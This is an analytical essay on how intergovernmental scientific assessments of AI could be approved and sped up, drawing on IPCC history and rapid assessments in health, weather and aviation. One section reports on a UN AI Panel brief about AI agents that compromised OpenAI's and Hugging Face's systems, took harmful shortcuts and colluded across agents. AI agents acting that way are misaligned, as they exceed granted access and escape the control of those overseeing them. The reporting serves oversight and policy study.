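Governments approved the summaries of all six IPCC assessments, and several of those assessments helped to shape climate treaties. Approval has probably made it harder for governments to dispute the basic science in negotiations, but it has not committed them to act on it. The record does not show that approval gave the assessments their influence on treaties. Approval mainly harms passages about which countries are responsible for climate change and whether international agreements have worked. An AI summary would need to address both questions for AI.

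### What approval has bought

*Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports* gives the completion dates of the six assessments, which show how closely each one preceded a treaty.

| Assessment | Completed | Years since the previous one | New climate treaty within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1990 | – | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, 1992 |
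| Second | 1995 | 5 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 |
| Third | 2001 | 6 | None |
| Fourth | 2007 | 6 | None |
| Fifth | 2014 | 7 | Paris Agreement, 2015 |
| Sixth | 2023 | 9 | None |

Observers of the talks rate the reports' influence highly. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) notes that each of the first four assessment reports had a reputation for advancing the negotiations. According to Keating's *Q&A* (2026) for the climate news site Carbon Brief, the fifth informed the Paris goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C.

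None of this isolates the effect of approval. Governments approved all six summaries, but a treaty soon followed only three of them. Timing and demand explain part of the difference. Bommasani recounts that when the UN set up the IPCC in 1988, it asked for material for "a possible future international convention on climate", so governments were already considering a treaty when they received the first report. Negotiators could also read the full chapters, so the science might have had much the same influence even if governments had not approved the summaries.

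Defenders of approval make the narrower claim that it gives governments ownership of a report. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved its latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that people expect this ownership to prevent governments from questioning statements they have approved when they meet in other forums, especially in the climate talks.

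The IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming tested that expectation. Governments had requested it when they adopted the Paris Agreement, and they approved its summary in October 2018. The United States had a statement added to the record of the meeting that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the climate conference two months later, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would "welcome" the report. According to De Pryck, the four countries worried that others would use the report to call for stricter action. They objected more to its consequences than to its science, and approval could not be expected to achieve much more than that.

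Civil society groups have also begun to submit the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits, relying on the summaries' political status, according to De Pryck. A government that approved a summary would find it hard to argue in court that it is unsound.

The best example of a gain is the carbon budget, the finding that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. It implies that people can emit only a limited amount more, which raises the question of who may emit it. *Changing climate change* describes how China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions at the approval session in September 2013. The reference stayed in, though it was reportedly the last part of the summary that delegates agreed. Countries with reasons to dislike the finding had now accepted it in writing, which a report by scientists alone could not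 have achieved.

### What governments change

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the drafts sent to governments with the final text for all eight summaries in the fourth and fifth assessments. Every summary grew, by 17 to 53 per cent. Half became easier to read on a standard measure based on word and sentence length.

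They also classified each of the 886 changes to the 2014 summary on climate impacts. The summary's writers made 598 of these before the approval session, after reading governments' written comments, most often to make the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained. The 288 changes made during the session more often concerned policy relevance, further examples and emphasis. Most of the editing was therefore ordinary review, which a body could keep without giving governments a veto.

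Politically sensitive passages changed much more than the averages suggest:

| Passage | Words in the draft | Words in the final summary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed warming (2013) | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| The apparent pause in warming (2013) | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Cumulative emissions (2013) | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Global economic impacts (2014) | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| International cooperation on cutting emissions (2014) | 677 | 233 | −66% |
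| Box on the climate convention's objective, synthesis report (2014) | 156 | 0 | Deleted |

Word counts are a poor guide to whether a text became weaker, because caveats also add words. The 2014 summary on mitigation (limiting climate change) grew by 27 per cent even though it lost most of its section on international cooperation. The researchers were also partly judging their own process, because one of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group behind the impacts summary, as Carnegie Science noted when it announced the results.

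Field himself does not think governments' influence is neutral. In the Associated Press's *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), he compared the process to a pair of valves. Scientists can move findings into or out of the summary, but governments can only move them out. He thought this helped explain why IPCC findings "always feel so measured and carefully couched".

The record of the Berlin session that approved the mitigation summary in April 2014 only partly supports him. At China's suggestion, delegates deleted a warning that "higher temperatures cannot be excluded" because of uncertainty about how the climate will respond. After objections from Saudi Arabia and Bolivia, they changed "fundamental" changes to energy systems to "large-scale" ones. But Saint Lucia, a small island state, obtained a new paragraph on how far emissions from energy supply would have to fall.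 Several developing countries also tried and failed to remove the finding that emissions would need to fall by 40 to 70 per cent by 2050 to meet a strict target. Governments cannot add a finding that the chapters lack, but they can ask the authors to make an existing finding more prominent.

### The Berlin dispute

The draft that went to Berlin included figures showing emissions by region and by national income level. Rich countries still emitted the most per head, but most of the recent growth had come from developing countries. Governments were about to negotiate the Paris Agreement, where they would have to decide what each country should do, and such a chart could strengthen one side's case. According to David Victor, one of the report's authors, the countries that objected included Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia (National Geographic (2014)).

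Delegates agreed to delete the figures but could not agree on words to replace them. Many rejected the terms "developed countries" and "developing countries". The authors thought vaguer phrases such as "some other countries" were uninformative, so they proposed deleting the related text as well. One country then suggested at least pointing readers to the chapters containing the evidence. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt opposed this, and delegates removed two chapter references already in the draft. Germany also wanted to say that ten countries produced about 70 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry, but delegates did not agree to this either.

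Governments removed three figures and ten figure panels on country groups from the summary, according to Mach and colleagues. The IPCC's record of the meeting shows that even after these cuts, Saudi Arabia recorded a reservation about the same groupings in the full report. Nine other countries reportedly signed it (Inter Press Service, *IPCC Climate Report Calls for "Major Institutional Change"*, 2014).

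The section on international cooperation fared worse. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had drafted it with a Chinese colleague, described what happened in a letter to the session's co-chairs, which he published as *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken* (Stavins, 2014). Delegates reached the section at about ten o'clock on the last Friday night and sent it to a small group, which had two hours to find acceptable wording. The group reached agreement by deleting almost 75 per cent of the text, including nearly all the examples. It sometimes deleted text because only one or two countries objected. (Mach and colleagues' figure of 66 per cent comes from comparing different drafts.)

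Stavins blamed the procedure rather than the delegates. Several of them also negotiated in the UN climate talks, so the IPCC was asking them to approve an assessment of agreements they had helped to make. He called this an "irreconcilable conflict of interest". He later pointed out in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* that governments had added nothing to the section, and had cut it because they could not agree with one another.

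The three co-chairs replied in a letter, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They reminded Stavins that the authors had also agreed to the final text, and that the chapters and the longer technical summary still contained everything the delegates had cut. They defended the shortened section as a credible document that represented "the current consensus between governments". This description is fair, but it is a significant concession, because readers of a scientific summary want to know what the evidence shows, and they could learn from this section only how much of it governments were prepared to accept.

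Authors have some power to resist changes by government delegates. De Pryck recounts the experience of John Broome, a philosopher who helped write the fifth assessment's synthesis report. When delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice, the authors threatened to resign, and delegates found a compromise the next day. But De Pryck also suggests that authors may censor themselves when they expect a government to find a sentence unacceptable, and these omissions can't be counted by comparing drafts.

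The evidence was never secret, because the chapters survived intact and Victor and his colleagues published one of the deleted charts in *Science*. But people read and report on the summary most, and after Berlin they could no longer use it to find the missing material.

AI has close equivalents of both disputed passages. The UN Panel's figures on the American and Chinese shares of computing power compare countries much as the Berlin charts did. An honest review of whether summit pledges or export controls have worked would be in the same position as Stavins's section, because the officials who negotiated the measures would decide what the summary could say about them.

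### Who controls the timetable

An approval session takes about a week, or two weeks if held online. This adds little to a cycle of six years or more, most of which authors spend on drafting and review. But IPCC governments also set the schedule and budget for reports, and these powers have recently caused far more trouble than any argument over wording.

The seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023. In January 2024, governments agreed to publish its final synthesis in 2029, but they could not agree on dates for the three main reports that must come first. They tried again in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok. The sixth attempt, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, also failed, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

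The dispute is about the global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a climate conference in late 2028. One group of countries wants all three reports to be ready for it. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal in wanting the reports on impacts and mitigation to appear afterwards. By the end of the Addis Ababa session, delegates had narrowed the choice to four schedules, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, sets out:

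| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The countries that want more time have good arguments. The IPCC selected authors only in August 2025, so the faster schedules leave about three years to write and approve everything, and governments with few climate specialists need time to review the drafts. Under all four options, two of the three reports would also appear after the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. But a government that would prefer a weak stocktake can make the same arguments, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive a government has.

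The talks also left the IPCC without an agreed budget. Governments met again online in early December and agreed a budget for 2027, averting a funding crisis at the end of the month. They put off deciding the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned that reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science working group, called the IPCC's announcement that work could continue "optimistic", even "misleading", because conditions would be very difficult.

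The deadlock has lasted nearly three years. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (Varadhan, 2026) reported that the deadlock could leave countries planning their next climate measures without agreed findings on important questions, such as how far some warming might be reversible. AI changes much faster than the climate, so a delay this long in an AI assessment would outlast several generations of models.

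Governments can approve a report's text without controlling its timetable. The UN General Assembly resolution that founded the AI Panel requires a report every year, so no government can hold up an edition by disputing its date. A future AI plenary could approve summaries under the same rule. It would also need secure funding, since governments can delay a report just as easily by withholding money.

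### Influence without approval, and approval without much influence

The example of UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee, suggests that a report can be influential without governments approving its text. According to Velasco and colleagues, the committee has fundamentally shaped safety standards around the world. Its 31 member states each nominate scientists. The UN's regular budget pays for the work, so the committee depends less on donors than the IPCC does.

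Leaving out government approval does not guarantee speed. UNSCEAR does not require it, yet its main report on the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 appeared three years later, and Velasco and colleagues consider the committee slow to respond to new issues. UNSCEAR's small membership also excludes most of the world's governments, and scientists from richer countries dominated its early work.

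UNSCEAR's success would be hard to repeat for AI. Radiation scientists can measure a dose in agreed units and compare it with decades of medical records, whereas AI researchers still dispute what many of their tests measure. The committee can also leave economic benefits aside, as Pouget and colleagues noted, but an AI assessment that covers opportunities cannot. UNSCEAR's most important readers, regulators such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, have their own specialists who can judge a report on its scientific merits. A foreign ministry without such specialists may depend more on knowing that its own government took part.

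Governments also approve the summaries of the biodiversity platform IPBES, yet its 2019 review still called for more effort to bring the results into policy. Approval was evidently not enough to get the reports used, which weakens the claim that it produces influence. However, the review came only seven years after governments founded IPBES, and the IPCC had the advantage of reporting to a single set of climate negotiations. The review also does not show that IPBES would have done better without approval.

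### Would governments play down the risks of AI?

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. The participants saw the appeal of an AI body modelled on the IPCC, but warned that the IPCC's reliance on consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates of risk. They added that its reports had tended to understate the pace of climate change. Jackson and colleagues expect an AI equivalent to face similar pressure, because leading developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to present their systems as safe.

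The warning is plausible, but Jackson and colleagues draw it from the climate record without testing it. Some of the IPCC's caution comes from scientists' own habits and would remain if governments took no part. AI developers would have no seat in an approval session either, so they would have to influence it through governments. The United States and China would have the clearest reasons to protect their companies, but countries that hope to attract AI investment might also prefer reassuring language. Governments without an AI industry could oppose such language, as Saint Lucia did in Berlin.

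What happens when governments disagree may matter more than how many are on each side. IPCC rules allow a summary to record differing views, for instance in a footnote, but De Pryck found that governments are reluctant to be named there and sometimes agree to delete the passage instead. Deleting a warning does more harm than deleting most other findings, because readers may assume that a danger the summary doesn't mention doesn't exist. If an AI body adopted government approval, dissenting footnotes like those once proposed for the UN Panel could reduce this problem, provided that the scientists' sentence stayed in whenever governments failed to agree.

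### What would settle the question for AI

The UN Panel can show how governments treat an assessment they did not approve. The most informative evidence will be in texts that governments negotiate, such as General Assembly resolutions. If governments relied on a specific finding that some of them disliked, that would reveal much more than a sentence thanking the Panel for its work. So would a government's rejection of a finding on the grounds that it had never agreed to it. Such a rejection would be the best argument yet for giving governments a say over the wording.

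The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, did not produce evidence of this kind. The Panel presented its preliminary report, and Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities. IISD (2026) reports that participants stressed the need for cooperation based on science, but its account mentions no government endorsing or disputing a particular finding. The meeting did not require governments to do either. Its only formal product is a summary by the co-chairs, which carries less political weight because governments do not negotiate it, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out.

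The review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027 will be a better test, because governments will have had the Panel's first full report for some months by then. Even that may be too early to judge, since governments are still arguing about who may use what remains of the carbon budget, which entered an IPCC summary in 2013.

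## How fast can an assessment be and still be reliable?

An AI assessment has to be quick because by the time policymakers have clear evidence of a problem, it may be too late to act. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, a term the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has also adopted.

The dilemma is worst when a step is hard to reverse. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them and the developer cannot take them back. A government that waits for proof that criminals misuse such a model will get it only after the copies have spread, but one that acts on a false alarm may ban something useful.

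Researchers need time to run a study and write it up before anyone can assess it, and officials need time to read the assessment. Assessors can shorten only the interval between the research and their own publication, and they usually do so by cutting back on review.

### What a delay costs

Take METR's estimate, which the UN Panel cites, that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If L is the age of the evidence and d is the doubling time, both in months, then the systems have since improved on this measure by a factor of

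growth = 2<sup>L/d</sup>

| Age of the evidence | Growth if d is 7 months | Growth if d is 4 months | What a one-hour task has become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 73 to 85 minutes |
| 15 months | 4.4 times | 13.5 times | 4.4 to 13.5 hours |
| 6 years | About 1,250 times | About 262,000 times | Seven months to 131 years of full-time work |

The Panel published its first thematic brief about two months after the news it concerned. If a yearly report has a cutoff for new research three months before publication, its newest evidence is 15 months old when the next edition appears. An IPCC cycle lasts roughly six years.

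The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant for six years, which nobody can guarantee. The result of 131 working years shows the danger of extrapolating and is not a forecast. The measure also covers only software tasks, ranked by how long they take a skilled person. METR counts a task length as within a system's reach if the system succeeds half the time, but a hospital or a bank needs a far higher success rate. A system that handles tasks four times as long also does not pose four times the risk.

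Even with these limits, the calculation helps to decide when greater speed is worthwhile. Cutting the age of the evidence from 15 months to two months removes most of the gap. Cutting it further, to two weeks, reduces the growth that readers miss from 22–41 per cent to 5–8 per cent. That reduction seems a poor reason to give up six weeks of checking unless harm is already under way.

Findings also age at different rates. A test score may be out of date within a few months, while the Panel's observation that developers design most of the safety tests for their own models could hold for years. Assessors could therefore review the slow-changing findings thoroughly and update the scores separately.

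### A preliminary report in four months

The UN Panel's 40 members met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and published their preliminary report 120 days later. Bengio described their process to the General Assembly (United Nations transcript, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The members divided the subject into seven themes and ranked the working groups they wanted to join. Everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule and raised problems at a weekly meeting of the whole Panel.

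In April the members met in Madrid and agreed on the report's scope and structure. They also set up a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. Most members then had two or three meetings a week. According to the United Nations, Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, said at the launch that they had written the report in about a month and a half and that its figures ran through May. The newest evidence was therefore a month or two old on publication, which is very recent for a report by 40 people in 37 countries.

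The preliminary report will be out of date before the Panel's next annual report, which is due for the Global Dialogue in May 2027. A delegate who relies on the preliminary report in April 2027 will be using figures that are 11 months old, and AI systems may by then be handling tasks three to seven times as long as they could when the figures were compiled.

The schedule left little room for outside review. Members could challenge one another's wording and add evidence, and Ressa told the Assembly that a member who could not support a passage could register an objection. But Bengio mentioned consulting experts outside the Panel only as something it might arrange later. Forty specialists can catch many of each other's mistakes, but they share a deadline and an interest in meeting it.

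The published text shows signs of haste. Several sources appear twice in the reference list, including a 2026 paper on flattering chatbots listed under two consecutive numbers. A passage on the weakness of AI testing wrongly refers readers to the section on market concentration instead of the one before it.

A more serious mistake is in the Panel's claim that schools have seen gains from AI tools that were designed around teaching and used by well-prepared teachers. Its only source is a 2017 study by Cristia and colleagues of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave laptops to schoolchildren in Peru. The study was not about AI, and it found no improvement in the children's test scores in mathematics or language. Other research may well support the claim, but an education ministry that followed the reference would find no evidence for it. An outside reviewer who checked the education sources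 would probably have noticed the error.

Speed also limited who could read the report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI provided the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French, so officials who work in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish had the conclusions without the evidence. This is awkward for a body meant to give every government the same information at the same time.

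None of these faults affects the main findings, and the Panel warned readers to expect some by putting "preliminary" in the title. It also wrote that any snapshot of such a fast-moving field "requires a commitment to revision". It has promised updates through the year, so it can correct the reference without waiting for 2027.

### The brief on the OpenAI incident

The Panel's list of possible thematic briefs included the environment, child safety and the use of AI in courts. Events then led the Panel to a different subject, the breach at Hugging Face. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents had compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems without a person directing the individual steps.

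| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirms that its agents were responsible |
| August | METR publishes its investigation |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its official report |
| 21 September | The UN Panel publishes its brief |
| 6 October | Three researchers publish a critique of the brief |

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* gives the July dates, and Washenko's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the date of OpenAI's report. The Panel therefore published its brief 62 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, but only 26 days after the company's full account. The Panel also had a diplomatic deadline, since it released the brief as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly.

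The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI labels its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, an "advance unedited version" on the brief's web page. This is a standard UN label for a document released before the organisation's editors have finished with it. It means that the wording may change, but it doesn't indicate how reliable the findings are or whether anyone outside the Panel has checked them. Neither the page nor the press release mentions an outside review. The Panel promises to post new versions at the same address and list the earlier ones below, so readers can see what has changed. It has not set a date for the next version.

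The evidence was more limited than the list of sources suggests. Panel members drew on disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research. They describe METR's investigation as independent, and METR is not part of OpenAI. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that OpenAI engaged METR and Redwood Research to do the work, and describes the planned review as brief and confined to a specific set of questions. METR had said that it would not be a comprehensive search for root causes. So when the Panel wrote its brief, nobody without a link to either company had investigated the whole incident.

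The Panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and noted that stopping this incident did not prove that people would keep control of more capable agents. It reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar dangers, but made no recommendations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), contains one of a member's sentences twice. It also makes a stronger claim than the Panel's assessment, that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a sweeping conclusion to draw largely from one case.

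Fifteen days later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) published a critique, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Tucker and Dignum had also co-written the July critique of the preliminary report. The three objected to the Panel's choice of case, how it framed the case, the solutions it emphasised and its own opacity, but not to its chronology.

Their main objection is that the Panel treated a company's failure as a property of its software. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules. Focusing on the agents' behaviour, they say, shifts blame away from the people who designed and supervised the test.

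They also object to the brief's language. The Panel had included a note explaining that words such as "cheat" and "try" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind. Tucker and colleagues found that the brief did not stick to this usage. Elsewhere, it says that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the sake of other agents. The critics think readers should treat an agent's written reasoning as plausible text, not as a record of its motives.

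The Panel discussed making companies pay for the damage they cause, but raised difficulties such as how to prove causation and how to handle losses too large for one firm. The critics think that ordinary legal liability already justifies action and can be applied without a contested theory of catastrophe.

The critics are right about the language, because a note on page one does little to help a reader who later comes across the word "willingly". Their charge that the Panel ignored the company's responsibility is weaker. The press release states that the immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", and the Panel's note on language attributes the agents' behaviour to deliberate corporate choices about training and access. The two sides largely agree about what happened but disagree about how to interpret it. Two months was enough to establish the main facts but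 not to settle their interpretation, and the Panel published the facts and its interpretation under the same label.

The question of why the Panel chose this incident is harder to dismiss. The Panel explains its choice by calling the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to losing control. If it had also published a rule for deciding which incidents deserve a brief, it would have answered the suspicion that members picked a case to suit their concerns.

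### Updates, alerts and a five-year study

The Safety Report's team has sped up more cautiously. It published its first Key Update in October 2025, on new AI capabilities and their implications for risk, and a second in November, on technical safeguards and risk management. In the first, Bengio explained that AI was moving too quickly for one annual report to keep up. Each update covered a few developments since the last full edition, and the team could return to the same subjects in the February 2026 edition.

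This arrangement has two advantages over a stand-alone brief. The update can be short because readers can find the background and methods in the full report, and the next edition gives the writers a scheduled chance to correct it. The weakness was the timing, since readers had only the January edition for nine months, then received two updates within six weeks and a full report ten weeks later.

An alert from the EU's scientific panel would be quicker and narrower still. Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for a model with systemic risk. The panel must give reasons and describe the relevant facts. The European Commission may then request information from the developer or evaluate the model.

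The standard, "reason to suspect", is deliberately low. It is enough to start an inquiry by people who can obtain better evidence, though it would be a poor basis for a finding in a scientific report. If the Commission investigates before acting, a mistaken alert would mean lost time and some legal fees for a company. But the Act sets no deadline for the Commission's response, so a fast alert may not lead to a fast decision.

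Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100) is at the other extreme, with a report every five years. Its second report appeared in September 2021, 14 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its third in November 2026. For almost four years, the latest AI100 report therefore predated the product through which most people first used general-purpose AI, so it could not guide decisions about chatbots in 2023.

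AI100's organisers want a record of how AI and its effects change over a century. The 2021 panel answered a set of standing questions that later panels can answer again, so readers will be able to compare what experts expected with what happened. Hurried annual reports rarely allow this comparison. A slow study is valuable for this, as long as readers do not treat it as current.

### Assessing outbreaks within days

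Other fields have published quick judgements for much longer. The table shows four kinds: outbreak assessments by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) and WHO, a yearly update of key climate figures, studies of extreme weather by World Weather Attribution, and first reports on air accidents.

| Kind of assessment | Usual time to publication | Checks before publication | What follows |
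|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak risk assessment | Days | Colleagues and, if time allows, outside experts | New versions as the outbreak develops |
| Indicators of Global Climate Change | Yearly | Journal peer review | The next year's edition |
| Rapid weather attribution | Days to weeks | Reviewed method, but usually no journal review of the result | Sometimes a journal article |
| Preliminary air accident report | 30 days | The investigating authority's own checks | A final report, normally after other countries comment on a draft |

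ECDC's 2011 guidance allows 24 to 48 hours for a rapid risk assessment. Because there is no time for a full review of the research, the agency does much of the preparation beforehand. Its staff work through set questions about how likely people are to catch the disease and how serious the consequences would be, and record how good the evidence is and what they do not know. WHO's 2012 manual sets out a similar method, in which assessors repeat the assessment as new information arrives.

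The COVID-19 pandemic showed how a rapid assessment can fail. On 14 February 2020, ECDC rated the risk to people in Europe as "currently low". European laboratories had confirmed few cases, but they were testing mainly people with a link to China. The virus was already spreading unnoticed in northern Italy, where doctors identified the first local case on 20 February. ECDC raised its rating to "moderate to high" on 2 March.

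The method worked in that it forced a revision within 17 days, but a delay of that length mattered a great deal that February. A health minister could easily have read "low" as a forecast, when it described only the little that ECDC could see at the time. AI assessors are in a similar position when few people are looking for a particular kind of incident, because a lack of reports may only show a lack of monitoring.

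WHO made a simpler mistake in late January 2020, when three of its daily reports gave the global risk from the new virus as moderate, although its own assessment was high. It then corrected the error in a footnote. Someone had summarised the evidence wrongly under pressure, though no expert had misjudged it. A second reader with the original assessment could have caught the error in a minute.

### Climate figures every year

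The IPCC's long assessment cycle leaves policymakers with ageing figures, so a group of climate scientists began updating the most important ones each year. Forster and colleagues published the first edition, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2022*, in June 2023. The updates follow the IPCC's methods as closely as possible and cover a short list of quantities such as emissions, human-caused warming and the remaining carbon budget. The journal publishes the draft and the reviewers' comments, so readers can see what changed during review.

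This is probably the closest model for updating an AI assessment. Its authors can work quickly because they don't reconsider which questions to ask or methods to use each year, and other scientists can check their work against the last IPCC report. No government has to approve the result.

Even so, the estimates can change a lot. The IPCC had estimated that from the start of 2020 people could emit another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The first yearly update put the figure at 250 billion tonnes from the start of 2023. Three years of emissions, at around 40 billion tonnes a year, account for only about half of the drop. The rest came from newer data and revised methods.

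A reader who saw only the two totals might think emissions had suddenly doubled. The revision was justified, but it shows why an update should separate changes in the world from changes in the measurement. In AI the confusion would be worse, because testers often replace a test when models begin to get nearly full marks.

### Attributing extreme weather

While a flood or heatwave is still in the news, World Weather Attribution tries to establish how far climate change made it more likely or more severe. Its scientists have published their procedure in peer-reviewed journals. They choose events by criteria such as the number of people killed or affected. For each one, they define the event, examine past weather records, test whether climate models can reproduce that kind of weather, leave out those that can't, and combine the results.

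In late June 2021, a heatwave struck the north-west of the United States and western Canada. The group published its analysis on 7 July. It found that without human-caused climate change the heat would have been virtually impossible, and at least 150 times rarer. The peer-reviewed version, by Philip and colleagues, appeared in December 2022. It kept both conclusions and the warning that temperatures so far outside the historical record made it hard to estimate how rare the event was.

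This is encouraging but only moderately strong evidence, since the same team wrote both versions with the same methods. Peer reviewers can find faults in an analysis but do not repeat it. The group also studies the kinds of weather its methods handle best, and heat is the easiest of these.

A less mature method did much worse. In September 2018, before Hurricane Florence reached the US coast, another group of scientists forecast that climate change would increase the heaviest rainfall by more than 50 per cent and make the storm about 80 kilometres wider. When Reed and colleagues repeated the work with many more simulations, in *Forecasted attribution of the human influence on Hurricane Florence* (2020), they estimated that rainfall increased by about 5 per cent on average and the storm's size by less than 2 per cent.

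The forecast got the direction right but was off by a factor of about ten. The scientists had been trying out a new technique in public, with few simulations and a storm approaching. To their credit, they published the comparison themselves. They could measure the error because the original forecast included numbers, rather than predicting only that the storm would be "worse".

### The first report after an air accident

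Air accident investigators can report quickly because they leave the cause for later. Under International Civil Aviation Organization rules, the country leading the investigation should send out a preliminary report within 30 days, which sets out the facts established so far and normally does not name a cause. Investigators aim to publish the final report within a year, after the other countries involved have had 60 days to comment on a draft. If they need longer, they should issue a statement on each anniversary of the accident.

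Readers may supply their own explanation when a report doesn't give one. In June 2025, an Air India airliner crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people. A month later, India's investigators published a preliminary report. They wrote that the switches controlling fuel to both engines had moved to the cut-off position, and that one pilot had asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other had replied that he had not. The investigators paraphrased this exchange and did not identify the speakers.

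Newspapers were soon discussing which pilot was to blame. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the US National Transportation Safety Board, called these news reports premature and speculative. The investigators had kept to the facts, but selecting which facts to publish can suggest an explanation almost as strongly as stating one. They might have done better to publish either the full exchange or none of it.

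Officials can also make claims that go beyond the report. When Ethiopia published its preliminary findings on the crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, the transport minister announced that the crew had repeatedly followed all the manufacturer's procedures. The US safety board later disputed this account of the crew's actions, but agreed that faulty flight-control software had played a central part. The UN Panel's bold press release is a similar problem, because most people learn about a technical report from the launch announcement.

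### Rapid and full reviews in medicine

Medical researchers have tested whether reviewing evidence faster changes the conclusions. A full systematic review, in which they try to find and judge every relevant study, often takes more than a year. A rapid review saves time through shortcuts such as searching fewer databases or having one person select the studies instead of two.

Watt and colleagues (2008), in *Rapid versus full systematic reviews: validity in clinical practice?*, compared rapid and full reviews on four topics: drug-coated stents, lung surgery for emphysema, liver transplants from living donors, and hip resurfacing. The rapid reviews were narrower and less detailed, but they did not reach the opposite conclusion from the full reviews on any of the four topics. This is reassuring, but four topics are too few to prove much. If rapid reviews went badly wrong one time in ten, four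 comparisons would still show no failure about two thirds of the time.

Larger studies have therefore imitated rapid reviews by removing material from full ones. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2018) took 60 reviews from Cochrane, a network known for thorough medical reviews, and tested whether a shorter search would have changed their conclusions. Searching only two databases, or one database plus reference lists, would have reversed about 2 per cent of the conclusions and made a larger share less certain.

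Marshall and colleagues (2019) did something similar with 2,512 Cochrane reviews, with less reassuring results. Searching only one large database did relatively little damage, but cruder shortcuts, such as keeping only recent or large trials, more often changed the estimated effect of a treatment or left the reviewers with no data. The reliability of a faster review appears to depend more on which shortcuts reviewers take than on how much time they save.

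Whether such error rates are acceptable depends on the decision. Wagner and colleagues (2017) asked 325 people who use medical reviews what risk of a wrong answer they would accept in return for speed, and the median reply was 10 per cent. No one seems to have asked AI policymakers, who might tolerate more error in a warning than in a reassurance.

Medicine is also an easier case than AI. Most of these reviews assessed whether a treatment worked, and could often draw on trials with comparable outcomes. A UN Panel brief on a new kind of incident has no such trials to draw on and must rely more on interpretation, which the medical comparisons do not test.

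A long review process reduces errors in assessing the evidence, but it also makes the review more likely to be out of date when it is published. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) followed 100 systematic reviews. For nearly a quarter, important new evidence appeared within two years, and 7 per cent were already out of date on the day of publication.

### Which safeguards the evidence favours

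The evidence best supports fixing methods in advance. World Weather Attribution's heatwave findings survived peer review, while the Hurricane Florence forecast, made with an experimental technique, was badly wrong. The yearly climate indicators depend on methods that the IPCC had already tested, and medical reviewers can save time fairly safely if they know which shortcuts do little harm. These comparisons are not controlled experiments, and heat is easier to study than hurricanes. But they all suggest that assessors should settle disagreements about method before an emergency.

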